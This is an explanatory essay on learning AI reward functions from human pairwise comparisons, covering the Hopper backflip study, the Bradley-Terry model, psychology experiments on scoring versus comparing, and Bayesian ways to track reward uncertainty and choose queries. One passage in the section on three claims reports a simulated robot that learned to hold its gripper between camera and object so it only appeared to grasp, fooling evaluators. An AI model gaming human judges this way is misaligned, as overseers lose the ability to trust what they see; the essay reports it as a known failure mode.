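# Reward uncertainty and active questioning for goals that people can judge but not demonstrate

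## What does it mean to learn a goal from human judgment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later attempts score higher. The method suits tasks with a built-in score, such as video games. Most things that people want done have no such score, so somebody has to convey the goal another way. In learning from human judgment, people watch the program's attempts and tell it which were better, and the program estimates the goal from their answers.

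Learning a goal from human judgment is useful when the goal is easier to recognize than to demonstrate or write down, as with a backflip. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that a program moves by applying force at three joints. Few people could steer it through a backflip by hand, and a formula that rewards backflips takes some work to write. But anyone who watches two short clips of Hopper moving can tell which one looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper to do backflips using about 900 such comparisons.

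### Rewards, trajectories and segments

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, higher for behaviour closer to the goal. For Hopper, the rule takes the robot's situation at one moment (its height, its speed, the angles of its joints) and the forces at the joints, and returns one number. The score of a longer stretch of behaviour is the sum of these numbers over time. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The clips of Hopper were segments of about a second and a half.

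The theory treats a person's judgments of backflips as if they came from a reward function in the person's head, though nobody has seen this function and it may not exist. The strict version assumes that the person always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. A looser version, described below, allows for mistakes. A reward model is a learned estimate of this hidden function, usually a neural network. Christiano and colleagues used a small one for Hopper, with two layers of 64 units.

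The reward model scores the program's behaviour in place of the person, who could never watch everything. According to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Hopper had about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the human evaluator spent less than one hour. Three processes run side by side. The program practises, and the reward model scores every step. The person occasionally compares two segments of this practice and picks the better one. The reward model is refitted after each batch of answers, which changes what the program practises next. Christiano and colleagues describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

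### Four ways to convey a goal

The most direct way to specify a goal is to write the reward function down. The researchers behind the backflip also tried this, and it took them two hours. The formula that OpenAI published multiplies the speed of Hopper's backward roll by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the robot's height, and small bonuses for pushing the joints in the direction they are already moving and for sliding backwards. It produced a backflip, but the researchers found it a lot less elegant than the one Hopper learned from comparisons. The formula contains no term for landing upright. To write a reward, a person has to translate the goal into quantities that the sensors measure and foresee what other behaviour might score well. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to begin. An error matters because the program will pursue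 whatever the formula rewards. DeepMind (2017), whose safety team worked with OpenAI on the method, warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could produce dangerous behaviour.

A person can also demonstrate a task by producing a trajectory or a text that shows how to do it. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, it pairs each recorded situation with the action the demonstrator took, and trains the system to predict the action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations, assuming that they roughly maximise it, and then trains the system on that reward. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, outline a common procedure: guess a reward function, find the behaviour that does best under it, and revise the guess until the expert's trajectory outscores everything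 the machine has produced. A single demonstration provides a lot of information because it shows a whole solution, but the person has to be able to perform the task with the machine's body. For Hopper, that means choosing three forces at once, many times a second, for a body very unlike the demonstrator's own. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, add that good demonstrations can be expensive to collect even when people are able to give them.

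A rating is a number that a person gives to one behaviour on its own. In TAMER, one of the better-known systems that learn from ratings, the trainer gives minus one, zero or plus one to each action they watch. Trainers don't need to be good at the task, but they must judge it accurately and consistently. If half a flip earns a 6 in the morning, an equally good half flip should earn a 6 in the afternoon, after two hundred clips. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about what these numbers mean. TAMER treats them as a fixed verdict on the action, whereas another system, COACH, treats them as relative to how well the machine is currently doing, so a clumsy half turn earns praise in the first ten minutes and none an hour later. In tests with synthetic feedback, whether the learning converged depended on whether the feedback had the meaning that the algorithm assumed.

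In a comparison, a person says which of two behaviours is better. They only need to recognise progress toward the goal. Christiano and colleagues instructed their paid judges to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with one button for a tie and another for "can't tell". Judges don't need an absolute scale, and their standard can drift over an afternoon without much harm as long as it is the same for both clips on the screen. But each answer gives very little information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it shows which clip is better but not by how much. Preferring a clean flip to a collapse is recorded in the same way as preferring it to a slightly less clean flip.

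Akrour and colleagues compare what three methods require. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires a number for every situation, inverse reinforcement learning requires a sufficiently good demonstration, and their own method required a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers. Their problems were small, and the "expert" was a program, but the contrast is still useful because it shows a tradeoff. Moving from formulas to comparisons makes each request easier for the person but gives the learner less information per reply.

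### The Bradley-Terry model

Distances can be recovered from comparisons if people are somewhat inconsistent. When two flips are nearly equal, judges will split, or the same judge will waver; when one is far better, almost everyone picks it. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into an equation. It assumes that the odds of preferring one option grow exponentially with its advantage in reward. For two segments, which it is usual to write as σ¹ and σ², the model is

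$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1) + \exp(R_2)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t).$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2. At each time step t of segment i, the reward model r̂ takes the observation o (Hopper's situation) and the action a (the forces at its joints) and returns a number. R is the sum of these numbers over the segment. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the bracket.

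Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 5 and the second a total of 3. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is exp(5)/(exp(5) + exp(3)), which simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Totals of 105 and 103 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, so the probability rises from 0.5 with no difference to 0.73 with an advantage of 1 and 0.98 with an advantage of 4.

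Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation by starting from people's answers and inferring the rewards. A training procedure adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices that people made. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chooses the first clip and 2.13 if the person chooses the second, in which case the network changes much more. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that a judge could not compare.

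The model assumes that odds multiply. If clip A beats clip B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this assumption alone is enough to derive the formula. The model therefore cannot represent a person who reliably, and for good reasons, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random. This correction lowers the 0.88 above to about 0.84 and caps the probability at 0.95.

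### Where the method came from

Statistical methods for learning from comparisons are much older than their use in robotics. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. One judge looking at the same two specimens on different occasions does not always pick the same one, so Thurstone assumed that the perceived excellence of a specimen fluctuates along a bell curve. He then used the share of wins to place specimens on a scale. In his simplest case, a specimen that wins 84 per cent of the time sits about 1.4 units above the other, where the unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the exponential version for chess players at about the same time, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered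 it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest to tests of taste and smell, where responses are subjective and the senses tire, so judging a few samples at a time is easier. He also noted that his formula and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge picked the first diet once in ten tastings and the other picked it seven times in ten, but when Bradley and Terry pooled the answers, the diets came out nearly level. The pooled scores described neither judge, and a reward model trained on many people's judgments can have the same problem.

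A second line of work comes from decision analysis, where preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking them to choose among options. It treats those values as unknown quantities about which one can hold beliefs. Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, put probabilities on the scores in the Bradley-Terry model and updated them with each answer to give a posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, restated the inference of rewards from behaviour as a problem of this kind. In 2012, two groups applied the idea to machines that ask an expert questions. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had a learner show pairs of short trajectories from the same starting point and keep a posterior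 over the behaviour the expert had in mind. Akrour and colleagues were interested in robot swarms, where an expert can tell whether the whole swarm did well but not what reward any one robot should get. Their learner showed the expert each new attempt alongside the best so far. Both groups tested their methods on simulated experts. Christiano and colleagues credited both, replaced the hand-built descriptions of behaviour with neural networks, and asked people the questions.

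### Three claims

The case for teaching machines this way rests on three claims, each of which can fail independently. One is that judging is often easier than demonstrating. This seems clear with Hopper, but it depends on the judge being able to see what matters. OpenAI described a simulated robot that learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added lines to the picture that showed depth.

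Uncertainty about the reward gives a learner a reason to ask questions. Suppose that after fifty answers two hypotheses fit equally well: Hopper should spin backwards, or Hopper should spin backwards and land on its foot. A learner that still considers both possible can ask a person to compare a spin that ends in a landing with one that doesn't, and the answer will probably change what it does. If it had already settled on the first hypothesis, it would have no reason to ask, and would train the robot to spin without learning to land.

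The last is that well-chosen questions save human effort. A query is a question the learner puts to a person, most often a pair of behaviours to compare, and active querying means choosing each one by what its answer is expected to reveal. Early in training, most random pairs show Hopper lying on the ground in two slightly different positions, and judging them is hardly worth the few seconds it takes. Christiano and colleagues used a selection rule that they called crude, and it made performance worse on some of their tasks, although a selection rule ought to be able to do better than chance.

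## Why can people judge what they cannot demonstrate?

People can judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate because judging avoids most of the difficulty of doing the task. Someone with terrible handwriting can still pick the neater of two specimens, because they can recognise neat writing without having a steady hand or knowing how the writer formed the letters.

Comparing two specimens is also easier than scoring them separately because each serves as the standard for the other, so the judge doesn't have to remember what a 70 out of 100 looks like.

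### Producing and recognising

To produce a behaviour, a person needs a suitable body, skill, speed and a known method. Nobody has a body like that of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, lecture slides on robot learning, Bıyık notes that people find it hard to steer robots with many degrees of freedom, or independently moving joints. An arm with seven joints requires control of all seven at once, but an ordinary joystick has two axes. Bıyık adds that people act poorly in risky situations and don't like their own demonstrations.

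The method is often the hardest part of a demonstration to supply. Even if each of Hopper's three joints could only push, pull or do nothing, there would be 27 choices at each step. At 20 steps a second, one second of movement would have about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences, and very few of them would begin a backflip. A demonstrator has to find one of those few, while a judge only has to assess a movement the program has already produced.

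A judge can also use knowledge that they couldn't write down, which philosophers and psychologists call tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Miller (1956) observes in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* that people accurately identify any one of several hundred faces and several thousand words. The same gap between recognizing and describing may explain why the researchers who wrote a formula for the backflip left out landing upright, though they would surely have noticed a bad landing on the screen.

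Memory researchers draw a similar distinction between recall and recognition. After studying a list of words, people in a recall test have to produce the words, while people in a recognition test see a word and say whether it was on the list. People usually do better at recognition, because seeing the word prompts the memory. The parallel with judging behaviour is loose, since someone judging a backflip may never have seen that backflip before, but in both recognition and judging, the person is given a candidate instead of having to come up with one.

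Researchers dispute how often judging really is easier than doing, but the dispute hardly touches tasks like Hopper's backflip.

### Why scores are unreliable

Scoring is also a form of judging, so the difficulty of demonstration can't explain why comparing should be better than scoring. The most useful evidence on that question comes from experiments on absolute identification, in which people see or hear one thing at a time and must label it correctly.

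In an experiment Miller describes, Pollack played single tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked listeners to identify each by number. Listeners made no mistakes when there were only two or three different tones, and rarely made any with four. They often made mistakes with five or more, and made many with fourteen, even though Pollack told them the right answer every time. Their answers conveyed about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to sorting the tones into six groups without error. Miller found similar limits for loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and other simple qualities, with an average of 2.6 bits, or about six and a half categories.

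A finer scale doesn't raise this limit. In another of Miller's examples, Hake and Garner asked people where a pointer stood between two marks. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could only name positions that the experimenters used. People conveyed about 3.25 bits in both versions. A score out of 100 could in principle carry 6.6 bits, about twice as much.

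Even so, 2.6 bits is more than the one-bit maximum for a comparison. A score may carry more when the things being judged differ in several ways. People conveyed 4.6 bits when locating a dot in a square, compared with 3.25 when locating a pointer on a line. But a person who has to combine Hopper's speed, height and landing into one number is again placing clips along a single line.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) point out in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that people fail to label things they can easily tell apart, so poor eyesight or hearing doesn't explain the limit. People almost never confuse two neighbouring tones when those are the only two in the experiment, but they do confuse them when the tones belong to a larger set. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps. When experimenters widened the range from 420–563 to 363–652 cycles per second, performance stayed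 almost the same.

Stewart and colleagues concluded that people judge each item against the previous one rather than against a lasting internal scale. In their model, a listener notices the difference between the current tone and the last one and adds it to the last label. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, the listener answers 7. The model accounts for a bias found throughout these experiments, in which answers lean towards the previous item. Items further back push answers slightly the other way. If the same bias applies to clips, a middling backflip would score higher after a superb one than after a collapse.

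In one test, the experimenters occasionally lied about the correct label. They might tell a listener that tone 3 had been tone 4. If tone 4 came next, the listener was more likely to call it tone 5, as one would expect if people base each answer on the previous label.

Other psychologists think the model goes too far. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* that it predicts most of the choices people make but not how long they take to make them. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, which the model could reproduce only by getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this effect when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates the effect's size.

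In 2009, Brown, Marley, Dodds and Heathcote tested three unevenly spaced stimuli. Simple addition fails in this case because the step from 1 to 2 differs in size from the step from 2 to 3. They concluded that purely relative models don't give a general account of how people label things. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (2009), Stewart and Matthews replied that people could learn the sizes of the gaps from differences alone. Their version of the relative model fitted the data nearly as well as the rival model, with a typical error of 0.066 in the predicted proportion of correct answers, compared with 0.059.

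*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) then tested the supposed mechanism directly. Participants saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and were asked how many steps each differed from the one before. They did badly, and their pattern of errors didn't match the one seen in ordinary labelling. Guest and colleagues think it more likely that people compare each line with examples stored in memory.

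The purely relative account is therefore in doubt, but both sides accept that people are much worse at labelling things one at a time than at telling them apart. A learner that shows two clips together avoids this problem, whether people have no internal scale or only a blurred one. The result from Guest and colleagues also suggests some caution about asking how much better one clip is than another, because the answers will be poor if judging backflips is anything like judging lines.

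### What happens to the noise

Thurstone gave another reason why a comparison can be more accurate than the two impressions behind it. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the mood cancels out when the judge compares them. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations, the noise in the difference is

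$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If each impression fluctuates by 1 point and the fluctuations are unrelated, the difference between the impressions fluctuates by 1.41 points. If mood moves them together, with a correlation of 0.8, the difference fluctuates by only 0.63 points. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it is and so exaggerate the gap. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting, and thought it safe to set the correlation, r, to zero for them.

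Noise matters a great deal when judgments are used to train a machine. Ratings have to be sensitive, because if a slightly better backflip gets the same score, the program won't learn to favor it. They also have to be consistent, because training will reinforce any accidental difference between scores. These requirements conflict. A rater who uses only "good" and "bad" can be very consistent but will miss small improvements. Trying to register every improvement makes it hard to give the same clip the same score twice.

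Suppose two clips deserve scores of 62 and 64, and a rater's scores vary around those values with a standard deviation of 5 points. The better clip will get the higher score only about 61 per cent of the time. If watching the clips together reduces the noise in the difference to 2 points, the rater will pick the better one about 84 per cent of the time. Matching that accuracy by averaging would take about 13 independent ratings of each clip.

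Comparisons also remain useful when every attempt is bad. Early in training, an honest rater might give nearly every clip a 1 or a 2, but can still say which of two failures came closer. That is enough for the program to learn which way to change.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

The numbers in that example are invented, and real people might not behave that way. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured how people behave on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, who were paid 20 cents each. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for each item or to choose the larger of two.

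Workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, counted misspelled words in paragraphs, guessed ages from photographs, and estimated distances between American cities. They also identified the pitch of piano notes and rated advertising taglines and the relevance of images to a search for "Internet".

Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons so they could judge both methods by the same measure. If a worker scored one circle at 30 per cent and the next at 40, that counted as choosing the second. Tied scores counted as half an error.

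| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Image relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

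Comparing was faster and led to fewer errors in all seven tasks. The largest gap in error rates, in percentage points, was for city distances. Workers who wrote down distances got the order wrong 46 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while those who chose the longer distance were wrong 17 per cent of the time.

Comparisons can be a better source of information than scores only if they are not just calculated from scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information to it. It may seem surprising that comparisons can ever be the better source, because anyone with two scores can work out which is higher, so scores appear to contain the comparison and more.

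The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover this case, because people don't compare items by scoring each one and checking which score is larger. A worker can see that one circle is bigger than another without estimating either area. Choosing and scoring are separate measurements with separate errors, and the errors in scoring aren't necessarily smaller.

The conversion also rules out the explanation that the extra errors came from workers who scored everything too high. Shah and colleagues compared scores from the same worker, so such a worker would still have put the items in the right order. The extra errors must come from inconsistency within one person's scores, as one would expect from the experiments on labelling.

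However, the time savings may partly reflect the layout, since the comparison version showed the questions in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers had to give half as many answers, which would account for much of the saving in some tasks. The test also uses only the order of the converted scores and ignores any other information in them.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn people's goals is that the largest benefits came on tasks with a factual answer. The gaps were fairly small for taglines (29 per cent against 31) and image relevance (22 against 27), the tasks most like judging a backflip. These tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other, and some of that disagreement may reflect honest differences in taste.

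### When comparing gives the better estimate

Comparisons produce fewer errors per answer, but each one conveys so little information that the error rate alone can't determine which method to use. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately each method can recover the true qualities of a set of items from the same number of answers.

Suppose there are d items and n answers. Under scoring, each item receives n/d scores, and each score is the true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c. Under comparing, every pair receives an equal share of the answers. The worker chooses by the difference in quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_o, as in Thurstone's simplest case. The theorem gives the minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible estimation method on the true qualities that are hardest for it. When n is large enough, the average squared error per item is

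$$\text{scoring:}\quad \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

$$\text{comparing:}\quad \text{between}\quad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)). The qualities lie between −B and B, so two items can differ by at most 2B. Φ(2B/σ_o) is the probability that a worker correctly compares two items that far apart. κ is that probability times the probability of getting the comparison wrong, so it can't exceed one quarter.

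With ten items, 1,000 scores and a noise of 2 points, the scoring formula gives a squared error of 10 × 4/1,000, or 0.04, so the typical error is 0.2 points. Doubling the number of scores would halve the squared error. Doubling the number of comparisons would likewise halve the bounds for comparing, because they contain the same d/n. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, stress that this shared scaling was not obvious in advance. The choice between the methods therefore depends on how noisy the answers are, not on how many answers or items there are. A comparison carries at most one bit, but low enough noise can make up for this.

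The theorem is much less helpful about how low that is. Since κ is at most one quarter, 5/κ² is at least 80. The bounds can therefore guarantee a win for comparing only if σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and for scoring only if σ_o is more than about 70 times σ_c. Most real tasks presumably fall in between, where the bounds don't settle which method wins.

A learner needs some inconsistency in the answers to recover distances, so less inconsistency is not always better. As the answers become perfectly consistent, κ approaches zero and the upper bound becomes very large. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

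They suggest choosing by simply trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. They also tested both methods on their own data by repeatedly drawing five workers from each version of three tasks and estimating the true values from their answers, after rescaling the results to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, comparing instead of scoring cut the average squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes, the error fell from 0.508 to 0.444, but the results varied so much between draws that this is weak evidence. For spelling mistakes, scoring was very slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358.

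Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did in all three tasks. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well two orders agree, is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For city distances, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores. For spelling, it was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores, even though scores were slightly better at recovering the values themselves. A learner that only needs to know which behaviour is best therefore has more to gain from comparisons than one that needs accurate values.

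What a learner can infer also depends on which pairs it compares. Suppose it has 100 clips in two groups of 50 and compares clips only within each group, apart from one pair that joins them. It might learn the order within each group quite well but will learn little about how the groups relate. Shah and colleagues derived bounds on the total squared error that grow with the cube of the number of items for such a layout. The bounds grow only with the square when the learner compares every pair equally often, or compares each item with a few others in a well-mixed pattern. With no link between the groups, the learner can't place the clips on a common scale, which is why the researchers couldn't use their age data for the second analysis.

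### Comparing against demonstrating

All these experiments contrasted comparing with scoring. None of them asked people to perform a task and then judge other people's performances of it, so they provide no direct evidence that judging is easier than demonstrating.

The scoring tasks offer some evidence about the gap between judging and demonstrating. Workers who only had to judge which of two distances was longer did far better than workers who had to produce an answer by writing down the distance between two cities. But producing a number is very different from performing a backflip, and a worker who can't estimate miles may still know well where the cities are.

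A direct test would ask the same people to do a task and to judge other people's attempts at it. For example, each person could write a summary of an article and then rank summaries by others, while independent experts grade the writing and the rankings. If people who wrote poor summaries still agreed with the experts about which summaries were good, that would show that they could judge what they couldn't produce. The test would also have to record the time spent on each task, because judging saves effort only if it takes less time than demonstrating.

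Neither Shah and colleagues nor the psychologists ran such a test, and their results can't replace one. The case for judging over demonstrating rests on the argument about bodies, skill, speed and method, and on clear examples such as Hopper. This support is strong where people can't perform the task at all, but much weaker where they can. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, and their choice between them conveys at most one bit. They might have written a few good sentences of their own in that time.

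## How does a learner represent uncertainty about the reward, and when should it ask?

One choice between two clips is consistent with many different reward functions. A learner that fits a single reward model keeps only the function that makes the answers so far most probable. A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to every reward function it considers and updates those probabilities after each answer.

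### Updating on one answer

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the learner's probability for each reward function before the answer. The likelihood is the probability that a person would give this answer if a particular reward function were the right one, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies it. Multiplying the two, and then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior:

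$$P(r \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{answer} \mid r')\,P(r')}.$$

Here r is the reward function in question, and the sum runs over every reward function r′ that the learner considers.

Suppose the learner has three hypotheses about the reward for Hopper's backflip: only rotation counts, only landing counts, or both count. A full rotation earns 2 points if rotation counts, and an upright landing earns 2 points if landing counts. In clip 1, Hopper spins all the way round but collapses. In clip 2, it hardly spins but lands on its foot. The person picks clip 2.

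| Hypothesis | Prior | Reward of clip 1 minus clip 2 | Probability of picking clip 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rotation counts | 0.33 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Only landing counts | 0.33 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Both count | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the probability in the fourth column divided by that column's total of 1.50. Rotation alone is now unlikely, but the learner can't rule it out, because people sometimes pick the wrong clip. The third hypothesis's probability is unchanged because it gave this answer a 50% chance, the same as the learner's average prediction across the three hypotheses.

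The posterior then becomes the prior for the next answer. Suppose the learner next shows clip 2 beside clip 3, in which Hopper spins fully and lands. If the person picks clip 3, the probabilities become 0.11 for rotation alone and 0.45 for each of the others. A learner that had kept only its best guess after the first answer would have been training Hopper to land without spinning.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same rule can interpret many other things people do. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the learner can treat this as a comparison between the movement cut short and the movement the robot was about to make.

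### Ways to store the uncertainty

A learner can store the probabilities of three hypotheses in a table, but the weights of a realistic reward function can take any value, so the learner has to approximate the posterior.

The simplest way to represent uncertainty about the reward is to assume that it is a weighted sum of a few features a person has chosen, such as rotation and height. The learner then keeps a large sample of possible weights, in which more probable weights appear more often. Each set of weights can score any trajectory almost instantly, and the sample can represent a belief divided between quite different goals. However, a weighted sum can only reward more or less of a feature, not a moderate amount.

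Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, showed that assuming a linear reward can prevent a robot from learning what a person wants. They had a robot arm play a version of mini-golf with eight targets, which each of ten people scored privately from 2 to 9. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. Under a linear reward, the best shot is always at an extreme of speed and angle, so a person whose favourite target was in the middle could never get the robot to aim for it.

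Their alternative was a Gaussian process, which puts probabilities on whole curves instead of on weights. It assumes that similar behaviours have similar rewards, so the learner can use an answer about one shot to predict the rewards of similar shots. It is most uncertain about shots unlike any the person has judged. After 15 questions with each method, the Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of people's answers to new questions and the linear model predicted 62 per cent. People rated the Gaussian process's final shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4. These ratings are better evidence than the prediction scores, because each person answered only five test questions. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually did as well. The main drawback of the Gaussian process is that it needs a lot of computation when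 there are many features, and somebody still has to choose the features.

Neural networks can learn from raw observations without hand-picked features, but they have too many parameters for a learner to sample from the exact posterior. The usual substitute is an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the answers. The learner treats the answer about a pair of clips as uncertain when the networks disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this with Hopper, and it has become a standard option. Users of the open-source library imitation, for example, can train an ensemble and select queries by its disagreement, according to the library's documentation, *Preference Comparisons*. But training five networks takes roughly five times the work of training one, and five is a very small sample of the reward functions that fit the answers, so the networks may agree only because they all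 make the same mistake.

Dropout takes less compute than training several networks. It switches off random units in a single network and treats the varying outputs as if they came from separate networks. Researchers dispute how well this variation matches the true posterior.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead track uncertainty in a small part of the network's parameter space. Their method, Preference EKF, builds on the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a hidden quantity, such as a robot's position, from noisy readings. Here the hidden quantity is the network's parameters and the readings are people's answers. The filter represents uncertainty as a bell curve in many dimensions, which requires storing a number for every pair of parameters. A network with a dozen inputs and two layers of 64 units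 has about 5,000 parameters, so tracking all of them would require storing about 25 million numbers.

To shrink the problem, Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly on a few answers and record how its parameters change. They keep the 200 directions that account for most of this change and restrict the filter to those, which takes 40,000 numbers. The learner can then draw any number of reward models from the bell curve and expand each into a full network. Each update uses only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods retrain on all the answers so far.

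Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions each. On average, it predicted held-out answers at least as well as ensembles, dropout and two other methods, and it trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. They checked calibration (whether things predicted with 80 per cent confidence happen about 80 per cent of the time) on only one task, where the method came first on one measure and second to the ensemble on the other. However, a program supplied nearly all the answers. The robots' final behaviour was also about equally good whichever method had learned the reward, so the clearest gain is in computing time.

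A bell curve also has only one peak. After the second answer about Hopper, the learner gave equal probability to "only landing" and "both". A bell curve would centre on a compromise in which rotation counts for half, which matches neither hypothesis. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for a single person's preferences, and neither it nor the competing methods predicted a crowd's answers well.

### When an answer is worth having

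Uncertainty about the reward matters when the learner can reduce it, because an answer may lead it to act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a learner that can't find out more, and simply maximises its expected reward, behaves exactly as if the average of its hypotheses were the truth. If "only landing" and "both" are equally likely, it gives full credit for landing and half credit for rotation.

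The value of an answer is how much it's expected to improve the learner's decision. Suppose a robot clearing a desk finds a page of notes. The owner wants the page either filed or thrown away, and the robot considers both equally likely. The right action gets a reward of 1, the wrong one gets -1, and leaving the page on the desk gets 0.2. If the robot doesn't ask, it would get 0 on average by either filing the page or throwing it away, so it should leave the page where it is.

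Now suppose the robot can ask, and the owner's answer is right 88 per cent of the time. Following the answer earns 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 on average, which is 0.56 more than leaving the page. The robot should therefore ask unless interrupting the owner reduces the reward by more than 0.56.

If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the page is rubbish, throwing it away earns 0.90 on average. If the owner then says "file it", the robot's confidence falls to 72 per cent, and throwing the page away earns 0.44 on average, which is still better than leaving it. Since the robot will do the same thing whatever the owner says, the answer is worth nothing. The question still has some information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, but that reduction doesn't affect the decision.

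With these payoffs, a single answer is worth nothing once the robot is about 92 per cent confident, but two answers can still be worth having. At 95 per cent confidence, hearing "file it" twice from the owner would lower the robot's confidence to 26 per cent, and it would file the page. Averaged over all the possible answers, asking twice is worth 0.05, which a learner that looks only one question ahead would miss. This figure assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, but someone who has misread a page will probably give the same wrong answer again.

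### What comparisons cannot settle

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant added to every clip's reward. Bıyık and colleagues handle this by setting the reward of an arbitrarily chosen behaviour to zero.

This is harmless when every attempt lasts equally long, but the constant can matter when the learner controls the length. Adding 1 to the reward at every time step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. In Hopper, however, it rewards the learner for continuing as long as possible, and subtracting 1 rewards it for ending the attempt quickly. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if attempts differ in length, because when an attempt ends can also leak information about the reward.

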